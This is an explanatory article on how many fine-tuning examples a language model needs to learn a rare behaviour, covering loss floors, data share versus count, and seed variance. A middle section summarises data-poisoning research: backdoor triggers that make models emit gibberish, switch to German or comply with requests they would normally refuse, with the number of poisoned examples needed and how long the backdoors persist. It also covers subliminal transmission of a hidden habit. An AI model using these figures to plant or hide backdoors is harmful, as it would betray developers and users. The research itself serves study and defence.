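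Loss can have a floor that doesn't limit accuracy. Suppose half the training replies to a certain request are "Which year do you mean?" and the other half are "What year is this for?" The average loss on the reply can't fall below log 2, or about 0.69, because the model can't predict which wording comes next, but it could still ask for the year every time.

The floor is hard to estimate from a fitted curve. For summarisation, Zhang and colleagues estimated the floor, E, at 0.98 with full fine-tuning, 0.2 with LoRA and 0.0005 with prompt tuning, which trains only a short series of vectors placed before the input. Yet a method that can change less of the model should, if anything, have a higher floor. The curves probably bent so little that a low floor with a small exponent fitted about as well as a high floor with a larger one.

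Models may even fail on examples they trained on. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and OLMo models until the training loss settled, then turned the training examples into multiple-choice questions. Across ten datasets, the models got an average of 15.3% of these questions wrong on all five tries. The figure may depend on the multiple-choice format, since a model could learn to write an answer without reliably choosing it from a list.

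Xue and colleagues identify five causes:

- The model lacks background knowledge that the example requires.
- The example conflicts with something the model learned in pretraining.
- Similar training examples have contradictory labels.
- Later examples overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones.
- Rare or complicated patterns get too little training.

The results of their remedies best support the first explanation. Training further on relevant documents before the same fine-tuning raised accuracy by 9.4 to 14.1 points on medical, legal and financial tests. More epochs of fine-tuning alone barely helped. An apparent limit on one model's accuracy may therefore disappear in another model that knows more about the subject.

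### Why lower loss may not produce a working behaviour

Suppose the first token of a reply alone decides whether the model asks a clarifying question or answers directly. Fine-tuning might raise the probability of the question's first token from 1% to 40%, reducing the loss on that token from 4.6 to 0.9. But if the first token of a direct answer has a probability of 60%, a model that always picks the most likely token still never asks. A little more training could raise the question's probability above 50%, and the success rate on such requests would jump from zero to 100%. This is one way a smooth fall in loss can produce the sudden improvements seen on some tasks.

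Studies disagree about how closely loss and performance are related after fine-tuning. *EvoLM* (2025) found almost no correlation between accuracy on various tasks and perplexity, a measure derived from loss. In *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (2026), higher learning rates with a standard training method lowered the loss on held-out mathematics data but made the model worse at solving school mathematics problems. However, O'Neill and colleagues found that lower loss went with better output among runs with the same model, dataset and training recipe. The rank correlations ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that runs with lower loss always had better output.

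These findings are compatible if loss is fairly good at identifying the best of several similar runs but poor at comparing runs that differ more. In that case, a developer could reasonably use loss to check whether more data are helping. They would still have to test the behaviour itself, because even a perfect ranking wouldn't show whether the best run succeeds 60% or 95% of the time.

Behaviours with several steps need much higher accuracy on each step. An assistant that uses a software tool may have to choose the tool, fill in each field, read the result and decide what to do next. If a task has ten such steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. If error falls as a power law in the number of examples, with an exponent of 0.3 and no floor, cutting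 the error on each step from 5% to 1% takes about 200 times as many examples.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic. Once a model is accurate, a small further gain lets it complete much longer tasks. Raising its accuracy per step from 95% to 99% increases the number of steps it has an even chance of completing from about 13 to about 69. These calculations assume a constant success rate and no recovery from mistakes. The paper reports that accuracy changes over the course of long tasks and that models may correct their own errors, so the true success rate on ten steps could be above or below 60%.

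### Two recent learning curves

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports results for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on different numbers of examples to answer questions using long documents. The model solved 13.7% of the test tasks before fine-tuning, 16.0% after 100 examples, 20.2% after 1,000 and 22.8% after all 9,625.

The score was still rising at the largest sample size, but more slowly. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 added 4.2 points, and the next increase, which was almost tenfold, added 2.6. At 2.6 points per tenfold increase, reaching 50% would take more than ten further tenfold increases.

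Accuracy stays low partly because an answer counts only if it meets every criterion for the task. The training answers were also imperfect. They came from a larger Qwen model that solves only 23.9% of the test tasks, and the researchers accepted any answer that met at least 60% of its criteria. More answers of this quality might not raise the score much further. The student model could do better, since reinforcement learning later raised its score to 24.6%, slightly above the larger model's.

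As in the GitLab experiment described earlier, the smaller samples probably also got less training. With the study's usual three epochs and a batch size of 32, 100 examples give about ten weight updates, compared with about 900 for the full dataset.

The overall score also hides a large difference between types of document. After training on the full dataset, the model's accuracy rose from 17.5% to 31.1% on fictional or unclassified material, but only from 9.0% to 12.2% on public documents. The training documents were rewritten public documents, so similarity to the training data doesn't explain the difference.

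Kong, Wei and colleagues (2025) saw faster progress in *ConCuR*. They used LoRA to teach QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, to write GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which the model wrote at least one correct kernel in ten tries.

| Training examples | Single operations | Combined operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 76% |
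| 552 | 72% | 84% |
| 1,105 | 80% | 89% |
| 2,210 | 86% | 94% |
| 4,892 | 91% | 95% |

On single operations, failures fell from 28% to 9% as the data grew about ninefold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5 if the floor is zero. Each column covers only 100 tasks, so a five-point difference between neighbouring rows could be chance, but the overall rise in accuracy is too large to be chance.

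Counting a task as solved after one success in ten tries is generous. With a single try, the model trained on all 4,892 examples wrote a correct kernel for 58% of the single operations. It failed all ten tries on 9% of them, which would almost never happen if it had a 58% chance on every task, so its chances must have varied a lot between tasks. Kong and colleagues don't report single-try results for the smaller datasets, so the curve shows how many tasks the model could solve at least once in ten tries as the data grew, but not how reliably it solved them.

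The choice of examples affected how reliably the model succeeded more than which problems it could solve at all. A model trained on 4,892 randomly chosen correct kernels scored 39% on single operations with one try, compared with 58% for a model trained on the curated set. With ten tries, the gap was smaller, at 84% compared with 91%.

### Not acquired, acquired narrowly, or acquired but unreliable

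A model may have a low success rate after training on a small sample because it never learned the behaviour, learned it only for certain inputs, or shows it inconsistently. For example, an assistant trained to ask for clarification using 50 questions about company accounts with the year missing might learn to ask only when a year is missing. Testing each request several times can help tell these problems apart.

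| Problem | Training requests | New requests with the year missing | Requests with something else missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not acquired | Almost never asks | Almost never asks | Almost never asks |
| Acquired narrowly | Asks | Usually asks | Rarely asks |
| Acquired but unreliable | Asks on some tries | Asks on some tries | Asks on some tries |

An assistant may fail to learn the behaviour because it had too few examples, too few weight updates or an unsuitable learning rate. If it fails even on the requests it was trained on, that is a reason to check the training settings before collecting more data. Xue and colleagues' models failed in this way on 15.3% of examples, although they learned most of the data around those examples.

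If the assistant has learned the behaviour only for questions that leave out the year, another thousand of them might not help much with requests that leave out something else. The training method can matter too. When Zhang and colleagues tested their translation models on source languages missing from the fine-tuning data, LoRA and prompt tuning generally did better than full fine-tuning, especially in large models.

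Unreliability is easy to confuse with narrowness if the test tries each request only once. If the assistant asks on 60 of 100 requests, it may always ask on those 60 and never on the rest, or it may have a 60% chance of asking on every request. In the first case, examples like the 40 failures are likely to help most. In the second, the assistant needs to become more consistent on requests it can already handle, and if its errors follow a power law, each further reduction in errors will take many more examples.

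Repeated tries can make up for unreliability when a program can check the results. A developer can ask for ten kernels, run them all and keep one that works. But an assistant normally gets only one chance to decide whether to ask a user for clarification, so its single-try success rate is the one that matters.

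## Does the number of examples matter, or their share of the data?

Suppose a developer has taught an assistant to ask for clarification by including 100 examples of it doing so in a dataset of 10,000, and now wants to add 90,000 ordinary examples. This would cut the share of clarification examples from 1% to 0.1%. If learning depends on the number of examples, the developer can leave the 100 as they are, but if it depends on their share, the new dataset needs about 900 more to restore the 1% share.

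Two studies seem to give opposite answers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that whether a model learns a behaviour depends on the number of examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that models memorised almost none of a set of facts when those facts made up less than a critical share of the data, even after thousands of exposures to each. Most of the difference probably arises because Souly and colleagues taught models one simple response, whereas Gu and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of separate facts.

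### A simple response to a cue

Souly and colleagues studied data poisoning, in which an attacker slips examples into the training data so that the model misbehaves whenever a trigger phrase appears. Researchers call this behaviour a backdoor. Apart from the attacker's intentions, a backdoor is a good stand-in for a rare behaviour because the pretrained model never shows it, the data contain few examples of it, and it is easy to test for.

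In the pretraining experiments, the behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Scattering 250 examples through the text was enough to teach the behaviour at every size, and 100 was not. The 250 examples made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's, a share more than 20 times as large.

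Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have cancelled out the effect of dilution. To check this, the researchers also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the results were similar. So the examples' share of the data had little effect over a fourfold range within the same model, but over the twentyfold range the model changed too.

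The fine-tuning experiment is closer to what developers do. The model had to learn to answer in German when the trigger followed an English question. Souly and colleagues started with 125,000 English questions and answers, added the trigger to some of the questions, and replaced those answers with German translations. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model they were about to train, wrote the translations, so the German was close to what it would have produced anyway. They fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. Training lasted one epoch with one example per batch, so the model saw each German answer once, and each answer produced one weight update.

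At all three dataset sizes, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 German answers. That is a share of 5% to 9% in the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% in the largest. The number needed therefore changed little, even though the share fell a hundredfold. The researchers ran most settings only two or three times, and many of those with 100,000 examples only once, so the data can't distinguish a constant requirement of 70 examples from one that rises from 60 to 80.

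The same pattern appeared in a harmful variant, in which the trigger made a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. It also appeared when the researchers resumed the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models with published training data. They varied the share, from 0.1% to 5%, of texts that switched from English to German, and the success rate depended mainly on how many of these texts the model had seen so far.

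### What the fitted formula predicts

Souly and colleagues summarised the German fine-tuning results in a formula:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here β is the number of examples of the behaviour and n is the total number of examples. When β is 0, the exponent is 1 and the predicted success rate is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each example of the behaviour multiplies the exponent by 0.9, and as the exponent shrinks towards zero, the predicted success rate approaches 100%.

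Rearranging the formula gives the count needed for a target success rate s:

β = log[log(n/2) / log(1/s)] / log(1/0.9)

For a 90% success rate with 1,000 examples in total, log(n/2) is 6.21 and log(1/s) is 0.105. Their ratio is 59, and dividing its logarithm, 4.08, by 0.105 gives about 39 examples of the rare behaviour. With 100,000 examples in total, the number needed is about 44. Making the dataset a hundred times larger adds only about five to the number needed, because n is inside two logarithms.

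| Examples of the behaviour | Predicted success, 1,000 examples in total | Predicted success, 100,000 examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 2% |
| 20 | 47% | 27% |
| 30 | 77% | 63% |
| 40 | 91% | 85% |
| 50 | 97% | 95% |

According to the formula, dilution matters most when there are few examples of the behaviour. The formula also implies much faster progress than the power laws in the previous section. Once the success rate is high, every seven or so additional examples halve the failure rate.

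The formula underestimates how many examples are needed, though. It predicts 80% at 32 examples for the smallest dataset and 37 for the largest, but the models needed 50 to 90. That gap is hard to reconcile with the paper's reported average error for the formula of less than one percentage point.

Souly and colleagues have reservations about their formula, which they found by symbolic regression, an automated search through combinations of simple mathematical operations. Many formulas behave alike over the range they tested, and the search can produce a different one if a few results are added or removed, or if different operations are allowed. The search also required the formula to include the size of the dataset, n, so its presence is not in itself evidence that size matters. The formula is a fair summary of how little dilution mattered for this behaviour, but it was not meant to predict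 how many examples a model needs to learn to ask clarifying questions.

### Learning rate, order and later training

The learning rate affected the number of examples needed far more than the size of the dataset did. OpenAI's service lets users multiply its standard learning rate, and the main experiment used a multiplier of 2. Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 examples in total and multipliers from 1 to 16. The success rate passed 80% at 20 German answers with a multiplier of 16, and at 90 with a multiplier of 1. However, using a high learning rate to make up for a lack of examples may damage the model's other abilities.

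Souly and colleagues tested how the timing of examples during training mattered in the harmful variant, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Examples spread evenly through training worked most reliably. When all of them came first, the ordinary training that followed erased most of the effect. When all of them came last, they worked if there were enough and the learning rate stayed constant. Under a schedule that steadily lowered the learning rate, late examples did much worse because the updates were tiny by then.

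The researchers were surprised that a small number of examples could have an effect at the start of fine-tuning but fail at the end, even with a constant learning rate. They have no good explanation, but suggest that the ordinary training may move the weights to a point where the behaviour is harder to learn. In pretraining, the amount of earlier text made no such difference. With the same learning rate, Pythia models taken from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and almost at the end all learned to switch to German within about four batches.

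Timing matters for facts too. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 billion parameters. A model given these texts only in the first quarter of training did not remember them at the end, while one given them only in the last quarter remembered more than a model given them throughout.

A behaviour can also disappear in later fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues took two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had learned the German response from 90 and 180 examples among 10,000, and trained them further on German questions with English answers. After 100 of these, about as many examples as it had taken to teach the behaviour, the trigger produced German less than 30% of the time. Further training on ordinary text weakened the behaviour more slowly. In the Pythia models, the success rate fell gradually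 over at least 1,700 steps, at different speeds in runs that had all begun close to 100%. A high success rate straight after training therefore doesn't show how long the behaviour will last, and a developer who plans several rounds of fine-tuning may need to include the examples again in the later ones.

### When a low share prevented learning

Gu and colleagues trained models with the Pythia architecture from scratch on a mixture of web text and invented biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's. They varied the wording and order of the sentences each time a biography appeared. To test the models, they had them complete a sentence about one detail of a person's life, such as the birth date or employer, and counted only exact matches as correct.

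A model with 410 million parameters was trained on 32 billion tokens, some of them from a set of 1.28 million biographies. Its accuracy was close to zero when biographies made up 30% of the data or less, and about 80% when they made up 40%. Accuracy rose more gradually for a 70-million-parameter model with 320,000 biographies. Averaged over three seeds, it was 0.8% at a share of 25%, 7% at 30%, 28% at 35%, 40% at 40% and 58% at 45%.

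These shares are very large for a rare behaviour, and longer training did not make up for a lower share. With biographies at 20% of the data, the researchers trained the smaller model on each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times. Both still scored close to zero.

The researchers also measured how much training the smaller model needed to reach a given accuracy at different shares. Above a share of about 40%, the number of steps was inversely proportional to the share, so halving the share doubled the training needed. The model therefore needed about the same number of exposures to each biography whatever the share, as a rule based on counts would predict. Below 40%, the rule no longer held. At a share of 25%, training took more than twice as long as predicted by an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares.

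The jump also appeared in the loss on the biographies, so it doesn't come only from requiring an exact match. Changing the batch size or the learning rate didn't change the general pattern. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also showed a threshold, although the researchers trained them on only 20,000 and 10,000 biographies, respectively, and for much less time.

### The capacity argument

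Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by the limited amount of information a model can store. Web text and biographies share this capacity, and training tends to use it for whatever lowers the overall loss most. The researchers compare this to filling a knapsack with the items that are worth most for their weight.

Let r be the share of biographies in the data, p the frequency of each fact within the biographies, and M the model's capacity in bits. Using one more bit to store a fact lowers the overall loss by r × p. For web text, they assume that loss falls with capacity as a power law, C + A/M^α, so one more bit lowers the overall loss by (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1). Storing the facts is worthwhile only if

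r × p > (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1)

All the facts are equally frequent, so the left side is the same for each of them, and if one isn't worth storing, none is. A small increase in r can make them all worth storing at once, and the ideal learner then goes from storing almost none to storing almost all.

This can happen even when the model has plenty of room for the facts, because the space is better used for web text. By Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, 1.28 million biographies would take up about 61 million of the 820 million bits that the 410-million-parameter model can store.

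The argument implies that when r is small, the minimum frequency at which a model can learn a single fact, r × p, should fall in proportion to 1/M^(α+1), where M is the model's size. Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies that appeared at very different frequencies. They predicted an exponent of 1.28 from the loss on web text and measured 1.15. With an exponent of 1.15, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

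Another experiment changed the frequency of each fact while keeping the total share of biographies in the data fixed. It discarded some of the 1.28 million biographies, so that each remaining one appeared more often. With 62.5% of them kept, the 410-million-parameter model still learned almost nothing. With 56.25% kept, accuracy jumped to 40%. Learning therefore depends on how often each fact appears relative to everything else, not on the total share of biographies.

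The theory describes an ideal learner at the end of very long training, and leaves out the order of examples, the learning rate and everything else about how a real model is trained. Most of the experiments start from random weights, while fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned from web text and usually doesn't see that text again. Gu and colleagues found that discarding biographies also helped when they continued the pretraining of existing models, but they did not test ordinary fine-tuning.

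### The share of each thing to be learned

The two studies conflict much less than they seem to if the frequency of each individual fact or behaviour is what matters. The behaviours that depended on the number of examples were always more common in the data than any single fact that depended on share. With 1.28 million biographies at a total share of 40%, each biography makes up about 0.00003% of the training tokens. The 250 gibberish documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model, five times as much, although that model was about 30 times larger than the one trained on the biographies. In the German fine-tuning experiment, the successful counts were at least 0.05% of the examples.

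Both findings could follow from a single rule. Above a certain frequency, whether the model learns depends on the number of exposures, and below it, more exposures barely help. The 70-million-parameter model showed both patterns, one above a 40% share and the other below it. Nobody has shown the same for a behaviour taught in fine-tuning, and Souly and colleagues may not have diluted their examples enough to find such a threshold. The comparison is also rough, because a token of gibberish and a token of biography don't take up the same amount of memory.

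Spare capacity probably also helps. GPT-3.5 Turbo could already write German and answer the questions, so it only had to learn to connect a phrase with a choice of language. That should take very little capacity compared with storing the birthdays and employers of a million people. Gu and colleagues tested the role of capacity in learning facts by varying the size of the model, but its role in learning simple behaviours during fine-tuning remains a plausible guess.

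The share of the data can matter for behaviours as well as facts. Gu and colleagues also mixed worked examples of one mathematical procedure, calculating the slope between two points, into web text and other mathematical documents. The points were random, so the model couldn't recall most of the answers, yet learning again began abruptly as the share or the model size increased. Although there was only one procedure to learn, a 70-million-parameter model trained from scratch has to learn a fair amount of arithmetic to follow it. The amount of new information a model has to learn may therefore matter more than whether it is learning a fact or a procedure.

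Other evidence on facts shows that dilution has a gradual effect. In their main experiment, Wei and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on the same inserted texts, repeated up to 256 times within either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For the same number of repeats, the model trained on the larger corpus remembered less on nearly every test. Limited capacity could explain this, but so could forgetting, because the larger corpus has five times as much other text between repeats. The experiments on timing show that forgetting occurs. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison that changes the gaps between repeats but keeps the inserted texts' share of the data the same.

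Share and exposure are also easy to confuse when training runs differ in length. If a dataset of D tokens makes up a share h of a training run of T tokens, the model sees it T × h / D times, so a longer run at the same share repeats the data more. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) looked for the best mixture of Wikipedia articles and web text for a 1.17-billion-parameter model, using trial runs one sixteenth as long as the full run. The best share in the trial runs was 85 percentage points away from the best share in the full run. When they also cut the datasets to a sixteenth of their size, so that the number of repeats matched, the gap fell to 10 points. They studied pretraining loss, but the same arithmetic applies when a developer tests a mixture on a small scale before fine-tuning.

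### What the other examples teach

Besides diluting the behaviour, the rest of the data can help the model learn what the behaviour depends on. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), adding examples without the behaviour raised its success rate from 0% to 72%.

Their experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a habit from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the habit. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of these lists never replied in German to ordinary questions. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the newly trained model replied in German to 72% of questions that mentioned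 Michael and to none of those that didn't.

The share of Michael's lists had fallen from 100% to about 5% of the data. Longer training can't explain the change in results, because training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German. A higher count wasn't enough either, since 100,000 of Michael's lists alone gave a success rate of at most 4%. The added examples also had to be similar to Michael's lists. In a related set of runs, the success rate stayed at zero when general instructions replaced the other users' lists.

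Clarke and colleagues suggest that with Michael's lists alone, the model can't tell whether the habit belongs with the name or with the task of continuing lists. It attributes the habit mainly to the task, which is absent from an ordinary question. The other lists show the same task without the habit, and so leave the name as the better explanation. They express the idea in a simple regression model:

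strength of the habit = 1 / [1 + c/n₁ + c/(a + q × n₂)]

Here n₁ is the number of examples with the name, n₂ is the number without it, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent resistance to changing what the model associates with the task and with the name. The model needs enough of both kinds of example. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 examples with the name give a strength of only 3% on their own. Adding 100,000 closely matched examples without the name raises it to 76%. With only 500 named examples, the strength would be 25%, and adding more examples without the name could not raise it much further.

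The model also needed a minimum number of Michael's lists. With 100,000 other lists, 400 of his produced no German, 500 gave a success rate of 18%, 650 gave 33%, and 1,500 gave 70%. A share that worked in a large dataset could fail completely in a small one, so share alone can't explain the results in this case.

This is an extreme example, because the training lists never showed the behaviour itself. Souly and colleagues' examples showed it openly, and a few dozen were enough. But the rest of their data also provided contrast, because it consisted of similar questions without the trigger, all answered in English. When the examples are explicit, such contrast may matter more for the false-trigger rate than for the success rate. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 90 examples taught a model to adopt a persona whether or not the trigger was present. When the same 90 were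 combined with 3,000 ordinary examples, the model learned to adopt the persona only when the trigger was present.

Other examples can also contradict the behaviour. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) describes training BabyBERTa, a small language model, on a simple rule while varying the number of examples and the proportion of exceptions. Without exceptions, the model did better than chance from about 400 examples seen four times each, or 200 seen ten times each. Where learning occurred, accuracy fell gradually as the proportion of exceptions rose. The share of examples that follow the rule matters directly here because exceptions give the wrong answer to inputs the rule covers.

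### How many updates contain the behaviour

The same 100 examples influence 100 weight updates if they arrive one per batch, but only four if they arrive 25 per batch. In their Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues found that models needed more examples when those examples made up a larger share of each batch. They suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that a model needs a certain number of successive updates that include the behaviour.

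It would help explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo needed so few examples. With one example per batch, each of the 50 to 90 German answers produced an update devoted entirely to the behaviour. When the researchers trained Pythia models on batches made up entirely of texts that switched to German, four updates were enough, but each batch held 1,024 texts, so those updates used about 4,000 examples. The required number of updates isn't fixed either, and these models also differed in size and learning rate.

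Results from Clarke and colleagues suggest the opposite. They trained Qwen3-8B on 500 of Michael's lists and 100,000 others, changing only the batch size. With batches of 16, 32 and 64, no run produced German replies to Michael. With batches of 128, one run in three reached 30% German replies to him, and with batches of 256, two in three reached 24%. Smaller batches spread Michael's lists over more updates. Over ten epochs, about 4,800 updates include at least one of his lists with batches of 16, compared with about 2,800 with batches of 256. If only the number of such updates mattered, the smaller batches should have produced more German replies.

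Learning began at around the batch size where the average batch contained one of Michael's lists. That can't be a general requirement, because 1,500 of his lists still worked among 400,000 others, when they averaged about one in every two batches. Dilution mattered more when the number of Michael's lists was close to the minimum needed. With 500 of his lists and batches of 128, the two runs with 25,000 other lists peaked at 10% and 24%, while the two with 200,000 peaked at 0% and 2%. With 1,500, every run peaked between 42% and 62%, however many other lists there were.

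For the assistant that has to ask for clarification, these results suggest that adding 90,000 unrelated examples probably won't require 900 more clarifying questions, especially if the original 100 were comfortably more than enough. But some of the added examples may be related. If 1% of them answer an ambiguous request directly, that makes 900 examples of the opposite behaviour. Clarifying questions would then make up only a tenth of the responses to ambiguous requests, which could matter much more than their 0.1% share of the whole dataset. Removing those 900 examples, or rewriting their answers as clarifying questions, would remove the conflict.

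## Why can the same data succeed in one run and fail in the next?

Two training runs with the same examples and settings but different random seeds usually differ in the order of the examples, the starting values of any new weights, and which parts of the network are switched off by dropout during training. These differences rarely decide the outcome when there are far too few examples or more than enough, but they can determine whether the model learns the behaviour at all when the number of examples is close to the minimum needed.

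Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, trained a 355-million-parameter model, RoBERTa-large, 59 times to detect false answers to questions, using 2,000 examples each time. Most runs scored about 97%, but 12 scored below 70%, several of them close to the 50% expected from guessing. The mean was 88%, a score that almost no run had. (The seed also determined which 2,000 examples each run drew from a larger pool, so the data varied a little too.)

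If a fraction q of runs acquire a behaviour, then

mean = q × (mean of successful runs) + (1 − q) × (mean of failed runs)

Suppose the model responds with a clarifying question to 90% of ambiguous requests after a successful run and to 2% after a failed one. If half the runs succeed, the mean is 46%. The mean would also be 46% if the rate were about 46% in every run, but then training again would hardly help. When the runs are split, the developer could train again and keep a run that worked.

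### From mostly failures to mostly successes

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied this change in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, and assigned random values to the weights in its final attention layer and its output layer, which produces the token probabilities. They then trained all the weights for two epochs on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

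| Share of multiple-choice questions | Accuracy of the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near zero in most runs |
| 10% | Two clusters, one near zero and one at 25% or more |
| Above 20% | Around 25% or more in every run |

Guessing among four options gives 25%, so a model that scores near zero isn't giving valid answers. The two clusters therefore differed in whether the model had learned to answer in the required format. Even the better runs generally fell short of the original model's accuracy. The number of questions rose along with their share, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

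Runs of a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also split into clusters, but at lower shares of questions. With 10% questions, all its runs scored around 25% or more. The larger model trained for five epochs and the smaller one for two, so the difference may not be due to size alone.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the probability of success often changes gradually even where single runs show a sudden jump. They trained small models from scratch to add long numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. As the models grew, the most common score jumped abruptly, while the fraction of successful runs mostly rose steadily. In a similar counting task, the mean score fell over a range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

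More data doesn't always remove the split between runs. In another experiment, researchers trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Other sentences in the data favoured one rule or the other. When 10% of those sentences favoured the correct rule, some runs scored near zero on new sentences that distinguished the rules, and others scored 80% to 100%. Even when all of them favoured the correct rule, some runs still learned the wrong one. An assistant learning to ask about ambiguous requests could face the same problem if every ambiguous request in its training data was also short. Some runs might learn to ask when a request is ambiguous and others when it is short, and more examples of the same kind would not correct the runs that had learned to respond to length.

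### Do the two groups come from the scoring?

A small change in token probabilities can switch a behaviour on or off, so accuracy might separate runs that are actually similar. To check this, Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers, which changes gradually. With 10% questions, the runs still formed separate groups, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). Nearly all the 5% runs had accuracy close to zero, but their losses also formed clusters.

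The loss on the training mixture, by contrast, had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds. Most of the mixture was news text, so a failure on the questions would barely affect the total. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The model never learned a conditional tool-use behaviour from fewer than 750 examples, and commonly learned it from about 1,000 or more. Near the boundary, four seeds with almost equal training loss had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

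Changing the random seed can also affect one behaviour but not another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model with LoRA to reason in Greek. The model reasoned in Greek every time with all three seeds, but the proportion of replies missing the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Each behaviour therefore needs to be tested separately in each run.

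### How well do reset layers represent ordinary fine-tuning?

Resetting layers probably exaggerates the effect of the seed. Zhao and colleagues reset them as a substitute for pretraining a model many times, which would take far more compute. Their models began with different weights in two important places and had to relearn skills that the original model already had. Ordinary fine-tuning starts every run from the same pretrained weights, and LoRA's added matrices normally leave the model's output unchanged at first.

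In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) separated the variation due to pretraining from the variation due to fine-tuning. They pretrained 278 small models on geometric relations between cities, changing only the seed, then fine-tuned each on a new geometric task. Accuracy on combinations of cities missing from the fine-tuning data ranged from 7% to 50%.

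They then fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each. The pretraining seed accounted for about 90% of the variance, and for 74% in a second test with 43 models and 10 seeds each. The best of the seven always scored between 34% and 45%, and the two worst never exceeded 10%, but one borderline model ranged from 9% to 31% depending on the fine-tuning seed.

This suggests that a developer who always starts from the same pretrained model would see less variation than Zhao and colleagues found, unless that model is borderline for the behaviour. The evidence is indirect because these models were tiny, trained for about 33,000 steps, and were tested on how well they generalised rather than on how well they acquired a behaviour from few examples.

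Runs can also differ widely without reset layers. Choi and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Mistral-7B on 100 examples of the false-answer task. The model replied "yes" or "no" through its original output layer and scored below 70% in 21% of runs. Some of this variation may come from the choice of examples, and a score below 70% doesn't prove that the failures formed a separate cluster. The general pattern that Zhao and colleagues found is therefore plausible for ordinary fine-tuning, but developers can't reuse their figures of 5%, 10% and 20% as thresholds.

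### What researchers learned from BERT

Researchers had already seen this problem with BERT, a 2018 Google model that developers usually fine-tuned to classify text. For *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four tasks, changing only the order of the data and the starting weights of a new output layer. On two of the smaller tasks, the scores clustered around two values, one of which was about what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. Data order and starting weights contributed about equally to the variation between runs, although the new layer held only 0.0006% of the model's weights.

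The failures that many people blamed on small datasets came largely from training for too few weight updates. In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) cut three datasets to 1,000 examples and trained with 25 seeds on each. With the usual three epochs, or about 190 updates, many more runs failed than on the full data. When they trained for as many updates as on the full datasets, no runs failed on two of the tasks and only one failed on the third. Accuracy was still lower than with the full data because there were fewer examples.

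In the failed runs, gradients almost vanished in the lower layers, so those layers barely changed and the training loss stayed at the level of guessing. One cause was a missing correction in the version of Adam, the standard training algorithm, that people used with BERT. The correction multiplies the learning rate at step t by

√(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t)

which is about 0.15 at step 10 and 0.31 at step 100. Without it, the early updates were several times too large. Restoring the correction, keeping the learning rate small and training for 20 epochs made the results far more consistent. On a test of grammatical judgement, the standard deviation across seeds fell from 25.6 points to 1.8, and the mean rose from 45.6 to 62.1. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, also blamed the missing correction and short training, and added that large parts of the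 pretrained network were of limited use for the new tasks.

These fixes removed most outright failures but not all the variation between runs. Mosbach and colleagues found that runs with the same training loss could still differ noticeably in accuracy on new inputs. A developer can spot an outright failure from a training loss that never falls, but has to test the model to find these differences in accuracy.

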